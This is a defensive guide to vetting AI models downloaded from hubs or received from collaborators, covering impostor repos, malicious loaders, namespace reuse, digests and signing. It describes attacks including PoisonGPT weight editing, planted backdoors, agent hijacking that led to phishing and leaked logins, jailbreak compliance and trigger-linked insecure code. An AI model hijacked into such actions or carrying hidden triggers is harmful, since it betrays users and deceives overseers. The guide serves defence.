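# Checking AI models taken from shared repositories or outside collaborators before use

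## What arrives with a model and what has to be checked

Most organisations that run AI models did not train them. They download them from a model repository, or hub, an online service where people publish models for others to use, or receive them from a contractor, research partner or supplier. The organisation or person taking the model (the importer) has to decide whether to run it, using what whoever supplied it (the publisher) provides and what the importer can find out alone. Some checks, such as comparing a file's fingerprint with a published one, take seconds, while others, such as searching a model for behaviour that someone planted during training, are still research problems.

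The largest hub is Hugging Face, which the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy in September 2026 for about $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), says the hub has more than 3 million models, 18 million users and 200,000 companies. The sale has not closed, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the companies still need clearance from regulators. Huang promises that the hub will stay open to every model builder and to rival hardware. He also says Nvidia is the hub's largest contributor of open models, with more than 500. After the sale, an importer who uses the hub's labels and scans to vet an Nvidia model will be relying on a company that Nvidia owns.

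### The files in a repo

One published project on the hub is a repo. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-20b*, a language model that anyone can download, has a fairly typical one. Its main files are these:

| File | Size | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three files ending in .safetensors | 4.79, 4.80 and 4.17 GB | The weights: the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves |
| model.safetensors.index.json | 36.4 kB | A list of which weights are in which file |
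| config.json | 1.81 kB | Settings for rebuilding the model's structure, such as the number of layers |
| tokenizer.json | 27.9 MB | The vocabulary for cutting text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and numbering them |
| chat_template.jinja | 16.7 kB | A small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads |
| generation_config.json | 177 bytes | Default settings for producing an answer, including which tokens end it |
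| README.md | 7.1 kB | The model card: origin, intended use, test results and limits |

Two further folders make up most of the repo's 41.3 GB, and an importer who needs only the files above can leave them out.

The table has no entry for the computation. *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (jifengwu2k, 2026) points out that the configuration holds settings and the weight files hold named arrays of numbers, but neither defines what to do with them. Program code does that. For common designs, the code comes with a library on the importer's own machine, usually Hugging Face's Transformers. For newer designs, the publisher often puts Python files in the repo. In a copy of *Kimi K2.7 Code*, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, most of the weight files are 9.81 GB each and the Python files beside them are 14 to 79 kB. Despite their small size, these Python files can do anything on the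 computer that the person running them can do.

### From the download command to the first answer

A single line of code can load a model with Transformers. Hugging Face's guides *Loading models*, *Hub Local Cache* and *Chat templates* describe what follows, roughly in this order:

1. The library looks up which version of the repo currently goes by the default name "main". The result is a commit identifier, a string of 40 characters that stands for one exact state of the repo.
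2. It copies the files of that version to the importer's disk.
3. It reads the configuration and picks the matching model code. To load a model that depends on Python code from the repo, the importer has to set an option named trust_remote_code.
4. It builds the model with random numbers in place of the weights, then loads the real weights over them. If the repo offers weights in the safetensors format, the library uses those. Otherwise it may fall back on pickle, Python's older format, which can run code as the file opens.
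5. The importer types a question. The chat template wraps it in markers that show who is speaking, and the tokenizer turns the result into numbers.
6. The model produces one token after another, and the tokenizer turns them back into text.

Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B descend from the same base model but need different markers around a user's message. Hugging Face warns that using the wrong markers makes performance drastically worse.

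Code from the publisher can therefore run before the model produces any output, so trying a model out to see whether it seems all right is a poor first check. The trust_remote_code option is not rare. For example, the sample commands for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, one of the leading models with downloadable weights, turn it on.

### A few basic tools

A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file. If any bit of the file changes, so does the digest. Hugging Face's cache guide gives the example of a small model with two successive commits. The README's digest changes from one beginning d7edf6 to one beginning 7cb18d, while the 321 MB weights file keeps a digest beginning 403450. An importer can tell from this, without opening the files, that the update changed the documentation and left the weights alone. The importer can also pin the model by requesting a commit identifier instead of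 "main", and will then keep getting the same version whatever the publisher uploads later.

A digest doesn't show who produced the file. If it is on the same web page as the download, anyone who can replace the file can replace the digest too. To let importers check the source, a laboratory can sign the digest of its weights file with a secret key. The importer then computes the digest of the downloaded copy and tests the signature against it using the laboratory's public key. The test fails if the file has changed or if the signature was made with someone else's key. Because the test doesn't assess the model itself, a bad model will pass if the laboratory signed it.

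The file format determines what a file can contain. Safetensors files contain weights and a description of their layout, but no executable code. GGUF, a format for running models locally, stores weights, settings and usually a chat template in a single file. Someone other than the original publisher often converts the model to GGUF. For example, ggml-org published *gpt-oss-20b-GGUF*, a conversion of OpenAI's model. The converted files have different digests from the originals, so OpenAI's digests can't be used to check them.

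Quantisation means storing weights at lower precision so that the model needs less memory. Training commonly leaves each weight as a 32-bit number. An 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values, and Hugging Face's *Quantization* gives the usual rule for mapping one to the other:

x = S × (x_q − Z)

Here x is the original weight, x_q the integer that replaces it, S the step between neighbouring values and Z the integer that stands for zero. If weights range from −1.28 to 1.27, with S = 0.01 and Z = 0, a weight of 0.4237 becomes the integer 42, which the computer reads back as 0.42. This shrinks a model with 7 billion weights from 28 GB to about 7 GB, but it changes nearly every weight slightly, so test results for the original model may not hold for the smaller one.

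An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes the behaviour of a larger base model. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* gives an example of a 6.3 MB adapter for a base model of about 700 MB. An adapter does not work without its base model, as Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* explains, so an importer who accepts an adapter has two sets of files to check, possibly from two publishers.

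### Five questions that people run together

Asking whether a model is "trusted" mixes up several things:

- Who made it?
- Are the files unaltered?
- Is it safe to open?
- Does it do what its documentation promises?
- Does it do anything else?

A model's files may have been altered even when the importer knows who made the model. Hugging Face lets users propose changes to other people's repos and keeps each proposed version at an address under the original name. One proposed version of OpenAI's *gpt-oss-20b* contains a PDF, apparently a medical manual, that a user added to the model files. The word "verified" appears beside the upload. OpenAI's main version doesn't include the PDF. It looks like a stray upload, but an importer who downloaded from that address would have received a file that OpenAI never released, even though the company and repo names were correct.

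A file that matches its published digest can still be dangerous to open, because the uploader may have built an attack into it before release. The security firm JFrog found more than 100 models on Hugging Face that could run arbitrary code on the machine loading them, according to The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026).

A model file that opens safely may still not work properly. In July 2025, the changelog for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* recorded a fix to the chat template, which had been breaking tool calls (the model's requests to outside programs) in conversations of more than one turn. The fault posed no danger to the computer, but it disrupted a function that Moonshot AI had built the model to perform.

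The gap between documented behaviour and all behaviour is the hardest to close, and a tokenizer provides an unusually clear example. In July 2026 a contributor offered a replacement tokenizer for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* that would work without Python code from the repo, which looks safer. A user ran 1,016 test strings through the old and new versions and found no mismatches, but the same user's further tests revealed two faults. The new version could not format a chat at all. It also ignored a setting that keeps typed text separate from control markers, so if a person typed the characters of the end-of-message marker, the model would receive the real marker. A user's text could then pass for part of the conversation's structure.

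Nobody seems to have intended that. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model to appear only on a particular input. It can get past ordinary tests in the same way, and the person planting it can choose an input that testers are unlikely to try.

### Who could cause the harm

Anyone can open an account on a hub and upload a model, so strangers are the most obvious source of risk. The Next Web reported that by May 2026 Protect AI, a security company that scans the hub in partnership with Hugging Face, had examined more than four million models and flagged about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them. That is a little over 1 percent of the models, and it includes files that are only suspicious, so the headline's "full of malware" is an overstatement. Still, an organisation that downloads hundreds of models from unknown accounts should expect a few of them to be flagged.

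An impersonator uses a known publisher's name or a similar one. Impersonators are harder to spot because people often copy models for good reasons. For instance, one account's repo begins with a commit titled *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905*, which brings in the model card, licence and weights of a Moonshot AI model under another name. Because such copies are common, an unfamiliar account holding a famous model is weak evidence of fraud.

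An intruder who breaks into the publisher's account, or into the hub itself, can replace a model's files while keeping the correct name. Hugging Face had a break-in in July 2026, although its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models.

A dishonest collaborator can sabotage a model without breaking into anything, then sign it under their own name with a valid key. Checking the signature will expose an impersonator who lacks the key, but it won't reveal this sabotage. The collaborator may even know which acceptance tests the importer plans to run.

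Honest mistakes probably cause more trouble than attacks. After releasing gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI corrected the model's chat template and the setting that specifies which tokens end an answer. An importer who had pinned the first version would have kept the errors. Pinning blocks fixes as well as unwanted changes, so someone has to watch for new versions and decide when to update.

### The anonymous upload and the known collaborator

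With an anonymous upload, the importer has only the files and whatever the uploader wrote about them, and may have nobody to question or hold responsible. A well-known publisher does not necessarily give the importer more legal protection. Moonshot AI, for example, releases Kimi-K3, including the weights, code and documentation, "as is", without any warranty, and its licence excludes liability for damage.

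An importer can ask a known collaborator for training records, a list of the data and earlier models used, and file digests sent through a separate channel. A contract can make payment conditional on receiving these, require notice of later changes, allow the importer to repeat the collaborator's tests, and set out who pays if a statement about the model proves false. Because the collaborator could lose both the contract and their reputation, they have reasons to be careful that an anonymous uploader doesn't have.

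A contract helps only after someone notices the harm, and a well-made backdoor might stay inactive until the contract ends. People are also tempted to skip checks when they know the source. Hugging Face scans every repository for malware, however imperfectly, but a model sent privately by a trusted partner gets no scan unless the importer runs one.

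## Establishing who published the model

An impostor can copy a developer's logo and model card, choose an account name that looks right and inflate the number of downloads. All of these appear on the repo's own page, which makes that page a poor place to find out who made the model. It is better to start somewhere the impostor doesn't control, usually the developer's own website:

1. Open the developer's site from a known address, avoiding search results and links in messages, and find the announcement of the model.
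2. Follow the announcement's link to the repo, and write down the account name and repo name exactly as they appear in the address.
3. Look for Hugging Face's verification mark on the organisation's account.
4. Read through the account's history: when it began publishing, what else it holds, and whether everything arrived on the same day.
5. If the model comes from a collaborator, phone or meet someone already known there and ask them to confirm the account, the repo and the commit identifier.

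A link from OpenAI's site to a repo is evidence that OpenAI published the model, because only someone with access to the site can add it. Anyone can put a link to OpenAI's site in a repo. The phone call in step 5 works for a similar reason. If an intruder has taken over a collaborator's email and sent a link to a doctored model, an emailed reply asking "is this really yours?" goes to the intruder.

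The verification mark is useful, but it covers the account, not the files. It is also easy to confuse with the word "verified" beside a single upload, as appeared next to the stray medical PDF in the proposed version of gpt-oss-20b. Small research groups often have no mark, so its absence is weak evidence of a problem.

An account whose name exactly matches the company's may still belong to someone else, so the link from the developer's site is also needed. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes people registering names similar or identical to those of known organisations. If a company has never opened an account on the hub, a stranger may be able to take its real name.

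Some legitimate repositories will fail step 2. For example, developers seldom link to the GGUF conversions that other people make of their models. Anyone who imports a conversion relies on whoever made it, and has to either establish who that is or convert the original files in-house.

### The fake OpenAI Privacy Filter

In spring 2026, an account named Open-OSS published a repository called privacy-filter, the name of a model OpenAI had already released. The genuine model's address is openai/privacy-filter, according to heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository*. The security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in the imitation on 7 May and reconstructs the attack in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

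The attacker had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's real model card PDF. The only difference was an instruction for users to clone the repo and run start.bat on Windows, or loader.py on Linux and macOS.

The loader first printed fake training output to look like an ordinary loading script. It then called a function whose name suggested an integrity check. That function fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. The command was stored outside the repo, so the attacker could change what the malware did without making a new commit. The command downloaded another script, which requested administrator rights, configured Microsoft's antivirus software to ignore the next download, and launched an infostealer, a program that collects passwords and other secrets and sends them to its operator.

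This malware stole saved logins and session cookies from browsers, Discord accounts, cryptocurrency wallets, file-transfer credentials and screenshots. It worked only on Windows; on Linux and macOS, the hidden command failed without an error message. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the files on Windows to wipe the machine and replace every credential stored on it. Stolen session cookies can let an attacker into an account without the password or the second login step.

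Before Hugging Face removed the repo, it reached first place on the trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repo, 657 had names in one of two computer-generated patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. The download count doesn't show how many people ran the loader.

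The popularity figures were worthless here, and they would have been weak evidence even if real. A download shows only that a program requested a file, not that anybody inspected it, and likes are even easier to produce. A long record of use by identifiable organisations would mean more, because some of them would probably have noticed and reported theft, but this repository was less than a day old when it topped the list.

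The model card was no better as evidence, because its accurate statements about the model came from OpenAI and would have matched OpenAI's documents. The instruction to run a batch file exposed the repo. Step 2 of the procedure would also have been enough, because OpenAI's own link leads to a different account.

Some of the suspicious accounts that had liked the repo also followed an account named anthfu. On 24 April, anthfu had uploaded six repos named after DeepSeek, Qwen and other well-known model families. They contained a nearly identical loader that fetched its commands from the same address. Honest people who convert models also publish work from many developers, so a mixed collection does not by itself show bad intent. But six uploads in one day from an unknown account, each with its own loader script, should be enough to make an importer choose another source.

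### Fake Qwen2 models and other lookalikes

Attackers in a campaign that began in September 2026 did not use a convincing company name. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reported that Pluto Security had traced 31 malicious repos to seven accounts. The repos posed as small test versions of Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics processors, which are valuable for mining cryptocurrency.

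The most downloaded repo, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained a script instead of a model. The script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access. The attack relied on the user having turned on trust_remote_code, the option that lets a repo's Python code run, and needed no software flaw. The script started before any model would have loaded.

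By 28 October, that repository accounted for 28,412 of the campaign's more than 32,000 downloads. Pluto's researchers warn that a download does not necessarily mean an infected server, and they estimate that the attacker made only about $5,000. Hugging Face's automatic checks missed the threat because they look for known malware and dangerous file formats, and this was ordinary Python code that did something harmful.

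After complaints, Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the accounts behind the campaign's first wave, but 19 more repos appeared within days. When Antipov's article came out, a copy of the main repo was still available from another account. An importer can't assume that a model is safe just because the hub hasn't removed it.

*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, March 2026) describes a separate fake with 108 downloads. Its only payload was a 10.2 KB pickle file that opened a remote connection to the attacker. A language model capable of real work takes up at least hundreds of megabytes, so checking the file sizes would have exposed the fake. This check is useful, but it catches only fakes that don't include a working model.

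An impostor can publish an altered model under a name that closely resembles the original publisher's. Mithril Security, a French company that was developing a tool to prove where models come from, demonstrated this in 2023 with PoisonGPT. Its researchers edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. They uploaded the result under the name EleuterAI, omitting the "h". On a standard test of how well models recognise toxic language, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points. It opened safely and answered other questions normally, so anyone who overlooked the misspelling would have had little reason for suspicion.

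Misspelling a known name in this way is called typosquatting. *TypoSmart* (2025) gives the example of qooqle-bert, which is hard to tell from google-bert in many fonts. In work presented in June 2025, researchers compared the names of 1,020,755 Hugging Face models with those of the 100 most downloaded and counted 1,574 potentially malicious lookalikes. Only 10.4 percent of these, or about 164, had suspicious or harmful characteristics, a qualification often left out when the total is quoted. The rest may be legitimate copies and variants. Among 127,011 organisation names, the same researchers found 302 lookalikes, of which 4.8 percent, or about 15, showed explicit signs of malice.

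These are small numbers for a hub of that size, but a comparison with the top 100 leaves out lookalikes of less popular models. It would probably also miss a case like Open-OSS/privacy-filter, because the model it copied was a recent release and "Open-OSS" isn't a misspelling of "openai". Copying the address from the developer's site protects against both kinds of imitation.

### When a deleted name gets a new owner

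An account with the correct name can still belong to someone other than the expected publisher. In 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described how this happens and called it Model Namespace Reuse.

Programs usually request a Hugging Face model by the account name followed by the model name. Unit 42 gives the example of an invented dental company, DentalAI, whose model is at DentalAI/toothfAIry. Other developers build that name into their software. DentalAI later deletes its account, so requests for the model start to fail, and Hugging Face makes the account name available again. An attacker registers the name, creates a repo called toothfAIry and uploads a malicious model. Software that still uses the old name then works again, but it fetches the attacker's files.

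In that version, the outage might prompt the developers to investigate, but a change of ownership can remove this warning. Suppose another company, Dentalligence, buys DentalAI and moves the model to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so the developers' software keeps working. DentalAI's administrators then delete the old account, which nobody seems to need. When an attacker registers the old name and recreates the repo, the redirection stops and the developers' software loads the attacker's model instead of the genuine one, without an outage or any change to their code.

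Unit 42 tested this on two large cloud services, including Google's Vertex AI. Vertex AI lets customers deploy selected Hugging Face models in a few steps, and a green check mark means Google has confirmed that a model can run there. The researchers found several models with the mark whose original accounts no longer existed. They registered one of the account names, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own server, and deployed it through Vertex AI. This gave them control of the container (an isolated software environment) running the model. Their access within Google's cloud was limited, but a customer who deployed the model would have been running code from an unknown publisher despite Google's check mark.

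The researchers did the same with another abandoned name on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They obtained the permissions of the Azure endpoint running the model, which would give an attacker initial access to a customer's Azure environment. The researchers deployed the models themselves and removed the malicious code afterwards, so these were demonstrations rather than attacks on real customers.

The problem extends beyond the two services. Unit 42 found thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known, that referred to models whose names anyone could claim. The names appeared in default settings, documentation and example notebooks as well as in the code that loads models. Kaggle, a data science platform owned by Google, also listed vulnerable models. An importer can therefore receive a hijacked model without ever visiting Hugging Face.

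Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and marks them "verification unsuccessful", which blocks their deployment on Vertex AI. The scan should catch most abandoned names, but it would presumably miss one that an attacker registered before the next scan, since the author would then seem to exist. Unit 42 also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but describes no platform changes other than Google's scan. It warns that anyone who fetches models by name alone remains exposed.

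So an importer can't rely on having identified the publisher once. If an old address redirects to a different account, the importer should find out why and switch to the new name. Importers can protect themselves against later changes of ownership by pinning a commit or keeping an internal copy, and by checking the publisher's signature if there is one.

### How engineers choose models

Impostors imitate whatever people look at when they choose a model. For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face Deep Learning Model Registry*, Jiang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners about how they choose. The practitioners found it useful to know where a model came from and how easily they could reproduce its results and move it to their own systems. They also ran into missing information and models that performed worse than their publishers claimed. Twelve interviews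 are too few to establish how common any of this is, and the study predates most of the models that companies now use.

More recently, a US congressional investigation into Chinese models found that cost, ease of customisation and performance close to the best available were driving companies' choices, according to a report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. None of these factors helps to identify a publisher, because a malicious copy of a cheap, capable model is just as cheap and can be just as capable.

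A company that imports models may have many to keep track of. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that DoorDash, the food delivery company, told investigators it had authorised and deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way, meaning at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. DoorDash said that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, although it could move most other uses almost immediately. Confirming the publisher before adopting a model might take five minutes, which is little time compared with a six-month replacement.

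### Country of origin

An importer may object to where a company is based even after confirming that the company published the model. That objection is separate from the question of who published it. A genuine Alibaba repo passes every check above, and a fake repo is no safer if the impostor is American.

The congressional report, released on 20 November 2026 by the Republican chairmen of the two committees, argues for caution. Its foreword compares Chinese open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen argue that models are harder to trace than equipment because people can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. The report's 12 recommendations include a standard for recording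 where models come from and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

Anysphere, the American company that makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot AI. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the report, this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Someone who checked only the publisher would have recorded Composer 2 as American. Tests of whether one model was derived from another can sometimes reveal such a connection.

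Much of the rest of the report concerns national policy and is little help to an importer trying to predict what a model will do. For example, it draws on a September advisory in which the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese developers of training their models on answers extracted from American ones. If the accusation is true, the American companies have a serious grievance, but that isn't evidence that the Chinese models harm the people who run them.

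The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks in 2025. Some of the tests covered hijacking, in which an attacker tries to use malicious instructions to divert an AI agent from its user's task. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on login details. R1-0528 also complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique (a way of wording requests to get round a model's refusals), compared with 8 percent for the American models.

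NIST published these results alongside a statement by the US commerce secretary that American AI "dominates", so the agency was hardly a neutral judge. The gaps are too large to dismiss for that reason, but they show that the DeepSeek models were easy to fool, not that somebody planted a fault in them. The results also do not apply to Chinese models in general. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a newer model from another Chinese company. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks CAISI tried, delivered through emails, calendar events and documents, succeeded. Attacks that CAISI developed specially for each model were more effective. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the closed American ones. A company that had banned Chinese models because of the 2025 figures would have excluded what was probably the open-weight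 model hardest to hijack.

The security company CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports tests of the full DeepSeek-R1 model on 50 programming tasks. The researchers added irrelevant phrases to the instructions, such as a statement that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. They sent each task five times with each of 121 wordings, collecting 30,250 responses per model. A second language model graded the code for security flaws. It was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code when checked against a person's grades for 85 of the responses.

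Without added phrases, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 percent of cases. When the prompt said the code was for a control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2 percent. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, but it is 43 percent, or about 8 percentage points. Each wording was tested 250 times, so the difference is roughly 20 more vulnerable programs. Because CrowdStrike tried 121 wordings, the largest differences will be partly due to chance. Still, it found statistically significant effects for several, including mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, often after planning the task in detail. Western models almost always complied with such requests.

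It is disputed whether anyone intended this, though the motive makes little difference to an organisation whose code contains the flaw. The title of a 2025 policy brief from FDD, a Washington think tank, suggests that someone may have: *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias*. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It thinks a more likely explanation is that training the model to follow the Communist Party's line taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this affected the code it wrote. No experiment has settled the matter, but the modest size of the effect fits CrowdStrike's explanation better than sabotage, because a saboteur would presumably want the flaws to appear more reliably.

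People usually respond to worries about a model's origin by pointing out that anyone can download the weights, examine them and run them offline. This fully answers some of the worries, because a model on a machine with no outside connection can't send data to its developer, and the developer can't alter it or switch it off. Airbnb, for instance, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on infrastructure in the United States, according to Bot Mutiny. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, stresses that Chinese developers are subject to their country's National Intelligence Law even when they give their models away. The law matters a good deal for a chatbot hosted in China but less for a downloaded copy, unless the state influenced the model before its release.

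However, running a model offline doesn't change what it learned in training. CrowdStrike tested the raw weights, without DeepSeek's app or online service. CAISI also ran the DeepSeek weights itself, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The tendency to write insecure code and the weakness to hijacking were therefore in the files that an importer would download. An importer can open the weights, but they are billions of numbers that nobody can yet read reliably enough to rule out a hidden trigger.

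A rule about country of origin makes sense where a law or a customer's contract requires one. Otherwise, testing the model itself on the work it will do is likely to reveal more, and CrowdStrike recommends testing in the setting where the model will run. The tests should also use the languages its users speak. CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, but with only 7 percent in English.

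## Confirming that the files are the ones the publisher released

Even when the importer has the right repo, the files pass through the hub's servers and perhaps a mirror (a copy of the hub run by someone else), a company's internal cache, or a USB stick carried to a computer with no network connection. Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, count two parties when a publisher gives files straight to a user, three with a hub in between, and four with a mirror. A hub's login checks and audit logs don't cover the files after they leave the hub, so each extra party is another place where someone could alter them.

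An importer can pin a commit, compare digests, or verify a signature. Pinning takes one line. The other two give stronger protection but need some cooperation from the publisher.

### Pinning a commit

The importer can pin a download to a specific commit by finding the commit's identifier in the repo's history and passing it to Transformers through the `revision` option. A branch name or tag isn't enough, because the publisher can move either to a different commit. The tokenizer and any adapter load through separate commands, so each needs its own pin. If the publisher keeps the model's Python code in another repo, that code also needs a pin, set with `code_revision`. This pin is easy to forget, but it matters because the code can run commands.

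Pinning to a specific commit keeps out later changes to the repo, such as those someone made to the Mir2k models after upload. But the importer has to start from a good commit, because the newest one on the day after a break-in may contain the intruder's changes. Preferably, the publisher has named the commit in an announcement or a message.

A pin also protects against a dishonest server if the download program checks the files against the commit identifier. This identifier is a digest of the repository's contents and history, so Git, the version-control program that hubs build on, can detect files that don't belong to the commit. Download libraries generally fetch files one at a time over the web and rely on the server to send the right ones, so the server's label is the importer's only evidence that the files belong to the commit.

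### Comparing digests

The importer computes a digest of each downloaded file and compares it with a digest obtained through a separate channel. The usual method, SHA-256, produces a 64-character digest from a file of any size, and nobody has published a practical way to make a second file with the same digest.

A digest from the hub's page will reveal a damaged download or an altered mirror, but not tampering by someone who has broken into the hub. The publisher's website, a contract or a phone call to a collaborator is a better source for the digest. Kalu and Davis count digests that a publisher sends through its own authenticated channel as a form of signing. That may be enough signing for a project with one collaborator.

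Reading out 64 characters for each of 60 files is tedious, so the two sides can each list all the digests and compare a single digest of the list. They should compare the whole digest, because matching only part of it is much easier. Each character has 16 possible values, so an attacker who only has to match the first eight needs about 16⁸, or 4.3 billion, attempts. One modern graphics processor can make that many in seconds for a small file such as a configuration.

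### An altered configuration

Suppose a collaborator releases a model with three files and sends their digests separately. Before the importer downloads the model, somebody changes one line of the configuration. (These digests are invented and shortened.)

| File | Size | Digest from the collaborator | Digest of the download |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| model.safetensors | 14 GB | a3f6… | a3f6… |
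| tokenizer.json | 9 MB | 51d8… | 51d8… |
| config.json | 2 kB | 9c41… | e07b… |

If an attacker uses a collaborator's login to upload a new commit with an altered configuration file, a request pinned to the old commit still returns the original files, while a request for "main" returns the altered one. Neither request produces a warning about the change. If the attacker instead runs a mirror and serves the altered file under the old commit's identifier, even the pinned download may complete normally.

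Comparing each file's digest with the publisher's shows whether any file has changed and which one. An importer who checks only the weights, because they make up more than 99.9 percent of the download, will find that they match and miss a change in another file.

A signature check, which compares all three files with a list that the collaborator signed, fails. The software company Red Hat shows a similar failure in *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). It signs a small IBM model, deletes config.json and verifies the model again, which produces the error "Signature mismatch". The error doesn't name the missing file, so an importer would have to check the digests again to identify it.

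A more careful attacker would also replace the signed list, but the old signature wouldn't match the new list. The attacker could then sign the new list themselves. That signature would be mathematically valid, and only an importer who knew whose signature to expect would notice that it came from the wrong person.

These checks assume that the signature covers the configuration. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates that gets past signature checks because publishers often sign only some files, such as the weights. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but the paper describes this practice as rare on open hubs.

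### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard for signing a whole model at once. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, set out the format, and another industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, explains the reasons for its design in CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). Signing goes like this:

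1. The signing program computes a digest of every file. It can split very large files into portions so that several processors share the work.
2. It writes a manifest, which pairs each file's path with its digest. The manifest has a fixed layout, because the same list with different spacing would have a different digest.
3. It puts the manifest into an in-toto statement, a standard form for claims about software files.
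4. It signs the statement and wraps statement and signature together in one envelope.
5. It adds what a verifier will need, such as a certificate, and saves the result, called a bundle, as a small file beside the model.

The model's own files stay exactly as they were, so the method works for any format.

To verify the model, the importer's program checks the signature, then compares the digests listed in the manifest with those it computes from the files on disk. If any digest doesn't match, the model fails the check. CoSAI recommends doing this right after the download and again just before loading, since files can also change on the importer's own machines. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool for validating models on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many servers.

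A signature check can fail even when nobody has tampered with the files. IBM, which signs some of its Granite models, warns users to download the full large files before checking, because a copy made with Git may contain small placeholders instead of the weights. The check will also fail if the user has added a file to the folder. IBM's command sensibly skips Git's own files, but the signature doesn't protect anything the command skips, so the list of skipped files should stay short.

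### A key or a login

Traditionally, a publisher signs files with a secret key that it keeps for years. Sometimes an authority issues a certificate confirming who owns the key. Anyone who steals the key can sign as the publisher until somebody notices.

Sigstore, an open-source signing project, removes the need to keep such a key. The signer logs in through a service such as GitHub, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate tied to that login. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. An automated training system can sign the same way under its own identity. A public log records the signature and the certificate, so an importer can still verify the model long after the certificate expires.

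An insider with access to the right login can still produce a valid signature, so Sigstore goes too far in saying that the log stops a rogue insider from releasing models "as if they are signed by the company". The log makes the signature visible, but someone at the company has to be watching. An attacker can also still target the login, even though there is no long-lived key to steal.

### Whose signature to expect

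A verification program can establish which identity signed the files, but not whether that identity belongs to the right organisation. CoSAI therefore has the importer decide which identities to trust before checking any signature. For Granite, IBM's website lists the expected signer, Granite.Preview@ibm.com, and the login service that verifies that address. The importer enters both in the verification command, because a login service with weaker checks might let a stranger claim the same address.

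This separation is easy to lose. Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* instructs users to download the model, its signature and Nvidia's public certificate from NGC, Nvidia's catalogue of models and software. Someone who controlled NGC could replace all three. An importer can reduce the risk by confirming the certificate once through another route, then keeping that copy for later checks. A doctored verification program could also print "Verification succeeded" for anything. Nvidia is more careful about this program and recommends checking its digest on installation.

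### How many models have signatures

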